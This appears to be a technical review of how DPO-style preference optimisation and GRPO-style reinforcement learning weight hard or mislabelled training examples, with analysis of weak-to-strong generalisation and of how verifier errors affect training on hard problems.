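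Chen and colleagues trained three models on a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. Among the remaining pairs, which were not necessarily mislabelled, the hardest tended to have longer answers and more ambiguous preferences.

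Training a model to rank more pairs correctly does not always improve its answers. Early in training, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose along with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Later, the ranking kept improving while the win rate fell.

### Three definitions of a difficult pair

Several later methods give less influence to difficult pairs, but they define difficulty in different ways.

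Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, call a preference pair difficult if models trained on other pairs predict its label poorly. They split the data in half three times, train a model on each half and use it to compute the DPO loss on the other half. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the easiest pairs, which make up half the data in their main experiments.

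Selective DPO is close to selection by reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus a reference model's. At the start of DPO, every pair has a current loss of $\ln 2$, so the pairs with the lowest reference loss have the highest reducible loss. Selective DPO sets that ranking before training and doesn't update it.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) weights each pair's loss using the current margin $m$. The loss is $-p^{\gamma}\ln p$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The factor $p^{\gamma}$ shrinks the loss most on pairs the model gets wrong, the reverse of focal loss, which multiplies by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ to emphasise errors. The table gives the weight on each pair's update, including the effect of differentiating the factor.

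| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | Focal loss, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Compared with DPO, FocalPO mainly reduces the influence of pairs that the model ranks far on the wrong side. Liu and colleagues describe it as prioritising pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which is true only relative to DPO. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, and a pair at −2 still gets six times the weight of one at +2.

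The FocalPO paper also cites Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. But that finding is about pairs ranked by the probabilities of the answers, whereas FocalPO acts on the implicit rewards, so a pair can be misranked by one measure and not the other.

The third definition comes from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Many preference datasets include a numerical rating of each answer, usually from another language model, and Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if its two ratings are close. When they trained models with DPO on separate samples of 5,000 pairs, the samples with smaller rating gaps produced worse models. They attribute this partly to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers because the answers are so similar.

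Their method, MixDPO, keeps these pairs but changes what the model learns from them. It applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, in order from easy to difficult. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the closest pairs, which make up roughly a tenth of the data. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer without lowering the probability of a similar one.

A single pair can be difficult under one definition and easy under another. If a rater gives a wrong answer 9 out of 10 and a correct one 3, MixDPO counts the pair as easy because the gap is large. But the pair's held-out loss may be high, in which case Selective DPO would drop it, and its current margin may be negative, in which case FocalPO would reduce its weight.

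### What the win rates show

All three papers tested their methods on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a win rate that controls for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. The table shows win rates in percent, first for DPO and then for the new method. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come mostly from models.

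| Method and model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO, Mistral-7B | 15.1 → 27.1 | 12.5 → 28.9 | 10.4 → 17.0 |
| Selective DPO, Llama-3-8B | 18.2 → 24.9 | 15.5 → 25.3 | 15.9 → 24.1 |
| FocalPO, Mistral-7B | 20.6 → 22.5 | 18.6 → 20.1 | 16.4 → 17.1 |
| FocalPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2 → 54.7 | 47.5 → 49.8 | 33.1 → 34.6 |
| MixDPO, Mistral-7B | 5.1 → 7.7 | 4.7 → 6.7 | 10.0 → 10.2 |
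| MixDPO, Llama-3-8B | 9.4 → 14.4 | 16.8 → 36.7 | 20.4 → 16.6 |

Selective DPO has the largest and most consistent gains in the paper that introduced it. However, Gao and colleagues chose to keep half of the data after comparing win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, though with a different judge, so the reported AlpacaEval figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also acknowledge that the method favours longer answers.

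Pang and colleagues' rerun supports that concern. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so their absolute figures are hard to compare with the others. On the instruction-tuned version, Selective DPO's length-controlled rate was only 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. A gap that large may come from unsuitable settings.

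FocalPO's gains are mostly small. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the 2.3-point gain in the raw rate could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite rule, focal loss with $\gamma = 1$, and it did worse than DPO, which is direct evidence against giving misranked preferences more weight than DPO does. But the comparison is uneven because this setting changes DPO's weighting much more than FocalPO does, giving a pair with a reward margin of −2 about 36 times the weight of one at +2.

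MixDPO's results depend heavily on the gap below which it uses fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on pairs with gaps below 1.5, about half the dataset, the length-controlled rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 14.4% to 3.8%. They also found that fine-tuning on the closest pairs gave a better length-controlled rate than dropping them. That comparison doesn't show whether preferred answers from easy pairs would have worked equally well in the final stage.

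The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. None finds that DPO benefits from focusing on difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues that such pairs can harm DPO, but the two groups disagree about whether the preferred answers in those pairs are still worth learning from.

### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the harm comes from pairs that are too difficult for the model, not from wrong labels. When they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in one dataset, training on those pairs still lowered performance. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random examples into each batch helped.

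Reversing the labels is a weak test for label errors because it can only rule out that a clear majority of the labels are wrong. If 30% of the difficult pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on the smaller and cleaner Argilla dataset.

The evidence from model size is stronger. On Argilla, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates and found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The labels were the same, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the smaller model were useful to the larger one.

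### Losses that allow for wrong preferences

Another approach keeps every pair and builds the chance of a wrong label into the loss. Label smoothing assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and minimises

$$-(1-\epsilon)\ln\sigma(m)\;-\;\epsilon\ln\sigma(-m)$$

The weight becomes $\sigma(-m)-\epsilon$, so smoothing subtracts the same amount from every pair. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the weight is 0.02 at a margin of +2 and 0.78 at −2. A pair at −2 therefore has about 40 times the influence of a pair at +2, compared with seven times under DPO, so smoothing increases the relative emphasis on pairs that contradict the model. It does stop the margins from growing without limit, since the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and turns negative beyond it.

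In Gao and colleagues' experiments, smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.4$ changed DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 17.7% on Llama-3-8B. Reversing only the labels that a separate reward model marked as wrong raised the rates to 15.4% and 19.1%. These tests didn't add a known amount of noise to the labels, so the small effects could mean either that the labels had few errors or that the methods failed to correct them.

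A bounded loss can reduce the emphasis on contradicted labels. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives one from a statistical model of how people rank options. For a pair, the loss is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight is largest at a margin of zero and equal at +2 and −2. Like BrownBoost, the loss puts little weight on labels that the model strongly contradicts. The constant of proportionality is smaller for prompts where people's rankings are more scattered.

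Ratings can supply some of the missing information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds the size of the rating gap to the training signal, so that training distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones. It proves that accurate gaps allow faster learning than DPO and reports that errors in the gaps have a limited effect.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A supervisor with limited ability makes most of its mistakes on hard examples, whereas random noise affects easy and hard examples alike. Suppose a small model labels yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard, and is right on 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. A stronger model is right on 95% and 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the two models disagree on 14% of the easy questions and 44% of the hard ones. The small model is wrong in 72% of those disagreements, so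 upweighting the questions where they disagree would mostly train the stronger model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model on true labels and used its predictions on new examples as labels for a larger one, the student. They also trained the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

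$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to perform. The gains varied greatly. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

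Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student hardest where it most confidently disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards confidence in the student's own answer. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, this term has three quarters of the weight and the supervisor's label has one quarter. If the student disagrees with the label, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives the label a probability of 0.25, so the student can keep its own answer. Cross-entropy alone would keep pushing that probability towards 1.

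The confidence term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It slightly lowered performance for smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable.

Students could also learn the supervisor's mistakes before finishing one pass over the data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell. The student had seen each example at most once, so it had started to learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising repeated examples. Larger students still reproduced fewer of these errors than smaller ones, and the confidence term reduced them further.

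The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily. They also noted that pretraining text contains human answers to many of the tasks, which may have made the student models' knowledge unusually easy to elicit.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for limiting how closely the student fits its labels. For classification, it derives bounds that depend on the weak model's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. For regression, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the student trains until it reproduces every label, the disagreement disappears and so does the guaranteed gain. Upweighting the largest disagreements would tend to make the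 student lose that gain sooner.

### Training on easy examples for hard tasks

A developer can also avoid unreliable labels on hard examples by training only on easy ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note that even people who have or are studying for a doctorate get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. They asked how much worse a model does on hard questions if all its training examples are easy.

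Their main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on questions about school science, college-level science, general knowledge and mathematics. They separated easy from hard examples by seven measures, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the loss of other models. Some models were given only eight or ten examples in the prompt, while others were trained further.

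One study compared performance on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no examples. Easy data usually provided 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data did. For example, if a model scored 50% without examples and 60% after training on hard data, it would usually score 57% to 60% after training on easy data.

Easy data could even work better than hard data when hard examples had more labelling errors or were too expensive to collect in equal numbers. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, much as Burns and colleagues suggest weak labels do. The advantage may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training examples. Earlier studies found cases where hard data worked better, including one with BERT, a much smaller language model, and one that prompted GPT-3 with worked solutions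 of different lengths.

Gao and colleagues (2025) found that training on the easier half of the preference data produced better models than training on all of it. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved when 3-billion-parameter models ranked the pairs by difficulty, though slightly less than when models of its own size ranked them. A weaker model can therefore help choose training data for a stronger one, although it may exclude some pairs that only the stronger model could learn from.

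## How does reinforcement learning weight hard problems?

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt (often 8 or 16), and the verifier checks each one. Training then raises the probability of the accepted answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. The policy has no worked solutions to imitate, so it has to produce a correct answer itself before training can reinforce it. It rarely does this on hard problems, so what it learns from them depends strongly on how much weight the method gives to the rare successes.

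### The weights inside GRPO

The standard method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. It scores each accepted answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the pass rate is $p$, the average is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

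$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

GRPO gives the most weight to answers whose outcome is rare in their group. If the verifier accepts one answer in 16, that answer has an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others has −0.26. If it accepts 8, the accepted answers have an advantage of 1 and the rejected ones have −1. If it accepts 15, the one rejected answer has an advantage of −3.9.

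The weight of the whole prompt follows a different pattern. A share $p$ of the answers has the positive advantage, so together they contribute $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to the average, and the rejected answers contribute the same amount with a negative sign. If $g_{\text{acc}}$ and $g_{\text{rej}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of the accepted and rejected answers, the prompt's update is

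$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(g_{\text{acc}} - g_{\text{rej}}\big)$$

A prompt's weight is 0.5 when half of the attempts succeed and 0.24 when one in 16 does. That single success has almost four times the advantage of each success in a group where eight of the 16 attempts succeed, but there is one success instead of eight, so the prompt counts about half as much.

A problem's weight is zero when every answer passes or every answer fails, because all the advantages are then zero. This happens often on very hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 85% of groups.

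GRPO's weights are therefore closer to BrownBoost's, which fall again on examples the model gets very wrong, than to AdaBoost's, which keep rising. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace this shape to the training objective. Following the gradient of the average pass rate gives a prompt with pass rate $p$ a weight of $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which flattens this curve but leaves the weight at zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Maximising the average of $\ln p$ instead would give a weight of $1-p$, the same as in ordinary cross-entropy.

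### Methods that change the weights

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes the division by the standard deviation, so a prompt's weight is $p(1-p)$. A prompt with one success in 16 attempts then gets 23% of the weight of a prompt with eight successes, compared with 48% under GRPO.

DAPO (2025) discards every prompt whose answers all pass or all fail and samples new prompts until the batch is full. The discarded prompts would have contributed nothing to the update, so the filter doesn't change the relative weights of the others. Replacing them gives each update more prompts to learn from, but requires generating more answers.

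Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DARO*, learn the weights during training. They keep DAPO's filter, group the remaining prompts by pass rate and give each group its own weight $w_p$. With $L_p$ for the group's loss, training minimises

$$\sum_p \big(w_p L_p - \ln w_p\big)$$

For a positive loss, the best weight is $1/L_p$, so every difficulty level contributes the same weighted loss. Hard prompts gain weight when their loss is small compared with the loss at other difficulty levels. Zhou and colleagues approximate this loss as depending on $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and on the difference in length between accepted and rejected answers. The loss therefore doesn't measure how badly the policy does, and the learned weights partly reflect answer length.

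Heckel and colleagues propose asymmetric weights, which stay high as the pass rate $p$ falls. Their simplest rule, Linear-R, uses the weight $1-p$. Sqrt-R uses $\sqrt{1-p}$, and Plateau-R uses 0.5 when $p$ is below one half and GRPO's weight when it is above. All three also train on prompts where every answer fails. These prompts have no correct answer to reinforce, so the update only lowers the probability of the failed answers.

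Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that DAPO's filter reduces the weight of rare successes relative to failures. They prove that, for a prompt with true pass rate $p$ and groups of $G$ answers, filtering multiplies the average advantage of an accepted answer by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a rejected answer by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the factors are 1.00 for accepted answers and 1.92 for rejected ones. The researchers conclude that on hard prompts the policy mostly learns to avoid its past mistakes.

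The theorem doesn't establish this. The average for rejected answers grows because the filter removes groups in which every answer failed, where the advantages were already zero. In the remaining groups, each advantage is unchanged and the advantages still sum to zero.

The DA3PO method changes the balance between accepted and rejected answers by doubling the advantage of accepted ones whenever less than half of the group passes. A single success in 16 answers then has an advantage of 7.7, and the total push towards accepted answers is twice the push away from rejected ones.

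The table gives each prompt's weight relative to that of a prompt with 8 of 16 accepted answers, because changing the learning rate can offset any factor common to all the weights.

| Method | 0 of 16 accepted | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 | Reason for the treatment of hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Scales scores by their spread in the group |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Follows the gradient of the average pass rate |
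| DAPO | Removed | 0.48 | 0.48 | Spends updates only on groups with mixed verdicts |
| DARO | Removed | Learned | Learned | Balances the loss across levels of difficulty |
| Linear-R | 2 | 1.88 | 0.13 | Keeps training on prompts that GRPO neglects |
| Plateau-R | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | Stops the weight from falling on hard prompts |
| DA3PO | Removed | 0.97 for the accepted answer, 0.48 for the rest | 0.48 | Makes more use of rare successes |

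A developer can also sample hard prompts more often. According to Heckel and colleagues, the Kimi k1.5 language model was trained on prompts sampled in proportion to $1-p$. Multiplying this by GRPO's weight gives $(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at a pass rate of one quarter instead of one half. A prompt that the model always fails is then the most likely to be sampled, but it still has no effect on the policy.

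### Counting updates or counting samples

The best weight depends on what makes training expensive. Heckel and colleagues model one prompt whose pass rate rises at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$, where $\omega$ is the factor that a method applies on top of $p(1-p)$. The time needed to raise the pass rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is then proportional to

$$\int_{p_0}^{p_1} \frac{dp}{p(1-p)\,\omega(p)}$$

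If the integral of $\omega$ over the same range is fixed, the time is shortest when $\omega$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's factor.

This result is based on the number of updates. At a low pass rate, however, the policy needs about $1/p$ samples to produce one success. Counting samples instead adds another factor of $1/p$ to the integral, and the best choice becomes $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which gives the Sqrt-R weight. By the paper's formulas, Sqrt-R needs 25% fewer samples than GRPO to raise the pass rate from 3% to 100%, but it needs 11% more updates when the pass rate starts at 10%.

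The model treats each prompt separately and assumes infinitely many answers per step. It therefore supports upweighting rare successes, but not training on groups with no successes.

### Evidence that hard prompts help

Heckel and colleagues found that asymmetric weighting rules helped when the policy started with almost no successes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had not been instruction-tuned, on arithmetic puzzles that ask for an equation with a given result. Accuracy started at about 2.5%. It levelled off at about 74% with GRPO and with the version that uses weight $p(1-p)$, and reached about 80% with all three asymmetric rules. The methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps and diverged afterwards, when most remaining failures were on hard prompts. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results.

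A fourth rule, which gave every prompt the same weight, also stopped at about 74%. It flattened GRPO's curve by raising the weight of easy prompts as well as hard ones, and in this case that was not enough. Plateau-R also benefited from training on groups with no successes. When it ignored those groups, training was less stable and ended at a lower accuracy, though still above GRPO's.

The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model began at 1.3% accuracy, and groups with no successes dominated the updates so heavily that Heckel and colleagues had to ignore them for the first 50 to 100 steps. The asymmetric rules made no meaningful difference in two further experiments, where the policy had already learned to solve such problems through supervised fine-tuning and started at about 30% to 40%.

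Another approach is to choose hard prompts before training, without changing GRPO's weights. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, estimated each GSM8K problem's pass rate from five answers by the untrained policy. They trained on a tenth of the problems, chosen in one of four ways. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
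|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for every model. Its lead over a random sample, which a developer who doesn't measure difficulty would use, was between 1 and 5 points. The paper emphasises the large lead over the easiest tenth instead. Its abstract also claims gains of "up to 47%", which is higher than any gain in its main results.

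On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, training on the hardest tenth of problems beat training on a random tenth by 15 points for Qwen3-4B, 10 for Qwen3-14B and 4 for Phi-4. The training set had only 125 problems, so each tenth contained about 12. On 15 harder competition problems, training on the hardest tenth raised the number Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts from five to six (33.3% to 40.0%).

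Although GRPO gives hard prompts less weight than medium ones, hard prompts made the best training set because a prompt's pass rate changes during training. Pikus and colleagues measured the share of steps in which a group had both accepted and rejected answers. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 34% when training on the hardest tenth of problems and 4% on the easiest tenth, because the policy soon solved the easy problems every time. Across models and selection rules, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the gains.

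Five answers also give only a rough measure of difficulty. A policy that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The "hardest" tenth can therefore include many problems that the policy sometimes solves, and GRPO can learn from those. The results don't show that problems far beyond the policy's ability would work as well.

DA3PO reports the largest gains over a strong baseline. On seven mathematics tests, it raised average accuracy from DAPO's 34.6% to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Multiplying the advantage of rare successes by 1.5 gave most of this gain. Multiplying it by 2.5 did worse than doubling it, especially for the smaller model. Gan and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, and their only validation set was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that is also one of the seven tests. This could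 inflate the scores on that test, but the method also improved on the other six.

DARO's gains were smaller. Compared with DAPO, which uses the same filter, it raised average accuracy by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DAPO scored higher than GRPO on two of these three models and lower on the third. Dr. GRPO did not beat GRPO's average on any of them, but it also combines token losses differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its lower weight on hard prompts.

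### Forgetting mastered prompts

Concentrating on hard prompts may make the policy worse at what it can already do. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO but switched off its filter to track the prompts on which all 16 answers passed. These mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. After one more training step, the policy's pass rate on them had fallen to about 95%. They attribute the fall to forgetting, since mastered prompts have zero weight and nothing stops updates on other prompts from undoing what the policy has learned.

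Part of the fall could be due to chance. A policy with a true pass rate of 95% on a prompt will pass all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so prompts selected for a perfect score would tend to score lower the next time even if the policy had not changed. A second set of answers from the unchanged policy would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

MCPO penalises the policy for changing its token probabilities on mastered prompts by more than a small tolerance. It also keeps the weight at 0.5 for prompts with a pass rate between one half and one, whereas GRPO's weight falls as the pass rate rises over that range. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's percentage accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

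| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| New weights only | 40.4 | 31.7 | 84.1 |
| Penalty only | 44.2 | 33.8 | 86.3 |
| Both | 44.6 | 33.3 | 86.6 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Upweighting easier prompts did little by itself, which fits the result of the equal-weight rule on the arithmetic puzzles. MCPO also left fewer prompts on which every answer failed, although it gave hard prompts no extra weight. Liao and colleagues did not test upweighting hard prompts, so their results don't contradict the asymmetric rules. The results do suggest that a developer who uses such rules should also keep the policy from getting worse on prompts it has mastered.

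Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, pair a hard prompt, which the policy solves about once in eight attempts, with an easy one, which it fails about once in eight. The rare success has an advantage of 2.65 and the rare failure −2.65, so each update strongly reinforces the success and discourages the failure. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 22.2% of AIME 2025 problems within eight attempts, compared with 16.8% when trained on two prompts whose accuracy had varied most during earlier training. The hard prompt came from AIME 2025, so training on a test problem may explain part of that gain. On AMC 2023, the share solved within 64 attempts rose from 94% to 97%.

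### What the methods assume about the verifier

All six papers treat the verifier as error-free. Heckel and colleagues compare mathematical answers with stored solutions, Pikus and colleagues require an exact match with the final number, and Gan and colleagues use a rule-based checker. Zhou and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues in their pairing experiment also accept each automatic verdict as correct.

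The assumption matters most for prompts with no accepted answers. Suppose a stored solution is wrong and the policy solves the problem correctly every time. The verifier rejects all 16 answers, so the problem looks impossible. GRPO gives it zero weight and DAPO discards it, so the error wastes computation but doesn't affect the policy directly. Linear-R instead gives the prompt its largest weight and lowers the probability of 16 correct answers.

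Selecting the hardest prompts also concentrates wrong stored solutions. If 1% of the stored solutions are wrong and the policy never matches them, they could make up as much as 10% of the hardest tenth. GRPO would still give those prompts zero weight, but asymmetric weights would not.

A model's accuracy can improve even when the verdicts on its training answers are wrong. Heckel and colleagues chose a Llama model for their experiment on competition mathematics because earlier work had found that Qwen models improve on the same problems even with random or incorrect rewards. Most of the evidence for DARO, DA3PO and MCPO comes from Qwen models trained on mathematics, so it is harder to attribute these methods' gains to better weighting of correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer to a hard prompt is a more direct danger, because GRPO gives its largest positive advantage to an answer that is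 the only one accepted in its group, whether or not it is correct.

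## What happens on hard problems when the checker accepts wrong answers?

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 100 answers include 50 correct ones and one accepted wrong one, so 98% of the accepted answers are correct. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 answers include one correct one and about two accepted wrong ones, so only about a third of those accepted are correct.

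In general, if the policy truly solves a prompt with probability $s$ and the verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)f}$$

| True success rate | $f$ = 0.5% | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| 1% | 67% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 5% | 1% |

When the true success rate is below about $f$, most accepted answers are wrong. If $f$ = 2%, a problem the policy can never solve still has a measured pass rate of 2%, and the verifier accepts at least one answer in 28% of groups of 16. DAPO's filter keeps these groups because their verdicts are mixed. If only one answer in the group passes, GRPO gives that wrong answer an advantage of 3.9.

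The false acceptance rate can also change as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier without stored solutions that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's.

### Difficulty weights and false acceptances

Giving hard prompts more weight also gives false acceptances more weight. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and $f$ is 2%. The table shows the share of the total push towards accepted answers that goes to wrong ones, assuming large groups. The weights come from the formulas given earlier for each method.

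| Method | Weight of a 50% prompt | Weight of a 1% prompt | Push that goes to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.03 | 9% |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.17 | 18% |
| Linear-R | 0.49 | 0.97 | 45% |

Every row uses the same data and checker. Linear-R beat GRPO on Heckel and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where accuracy started at about 2.5%. If the checker had accepted 2% of wrong equations, 44% of the accepted answers at the start would have been wrong.

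### False rejections

A false rejection withholds reward from a correct answer but does not reward a wrong one. If the verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group of 16, GRPO gives the group zero weight, so the policy learns nothing from that answer.

False rejections also have little effect on the mix of accepted answers. At $s$ = 1% and $f$ = 2%, rejecting a tenth of the correct answers lowers the correct share only from 34% to 31%.

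When programs that compare answers with a stored solution make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. The 99% figure depends on how often the tested models succeed, so it would be lower for a policy that rarely does. Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based program.

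False rejections can also concentrate on hard problems. The verifier without stored solutions rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. In one study in the review, fixing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

At equal rates, false acceptances usually do more damage than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and injected errors into the checker's verdicts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean verdicts, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GSM8K in which false rejections did more damage.

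The policy's success rate may explain the difference. If 20% of the policy's answers are correct, a checker with 10% false acceptance and false rejection rates accepts eight wrong answers and rejects two correct ones per 100 answers. At a success rate of 80%, it accepts two wrong answers and rejects eight correct ones.

### Random errors

If the errors are random, training can succeed even when most accepted answers to a prompt are wrong. At $f$ = 2%, the verifier always accepts a correct answer but accepts any particular kind of wrong answer only 2% of the time, so training still favours the correct answer when averaged over many updates.

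Selecting one finished answer by the checker's verdict doesn't benefit from this averaging. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that training kept nearly all of its attainable gain under verifier noise that removed most of the gain from selecting answers. It ran most settings only twice.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, worked out how much of the average update remains. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the false rejection rate. The average verdict is

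$$f + (1-f-r)\,c$$

Subtracting the group's average score removes the constant $f$. Dr. GRPO's average update is therefore the error-free update multiplied by $1-f-r$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which random errors change, so the factor becomes

$$(1-f-r)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = f+(1-f-r)\,s$$

The next table applies this formula to an easier and a harder prompt.

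| Random error | Update left at $s$ = 50% | Update left at $s$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% false acceptances | 98% | 57% |
| 10% false acceptances | 90% | 29% |
| 10% false rejections | 90% | 95% |

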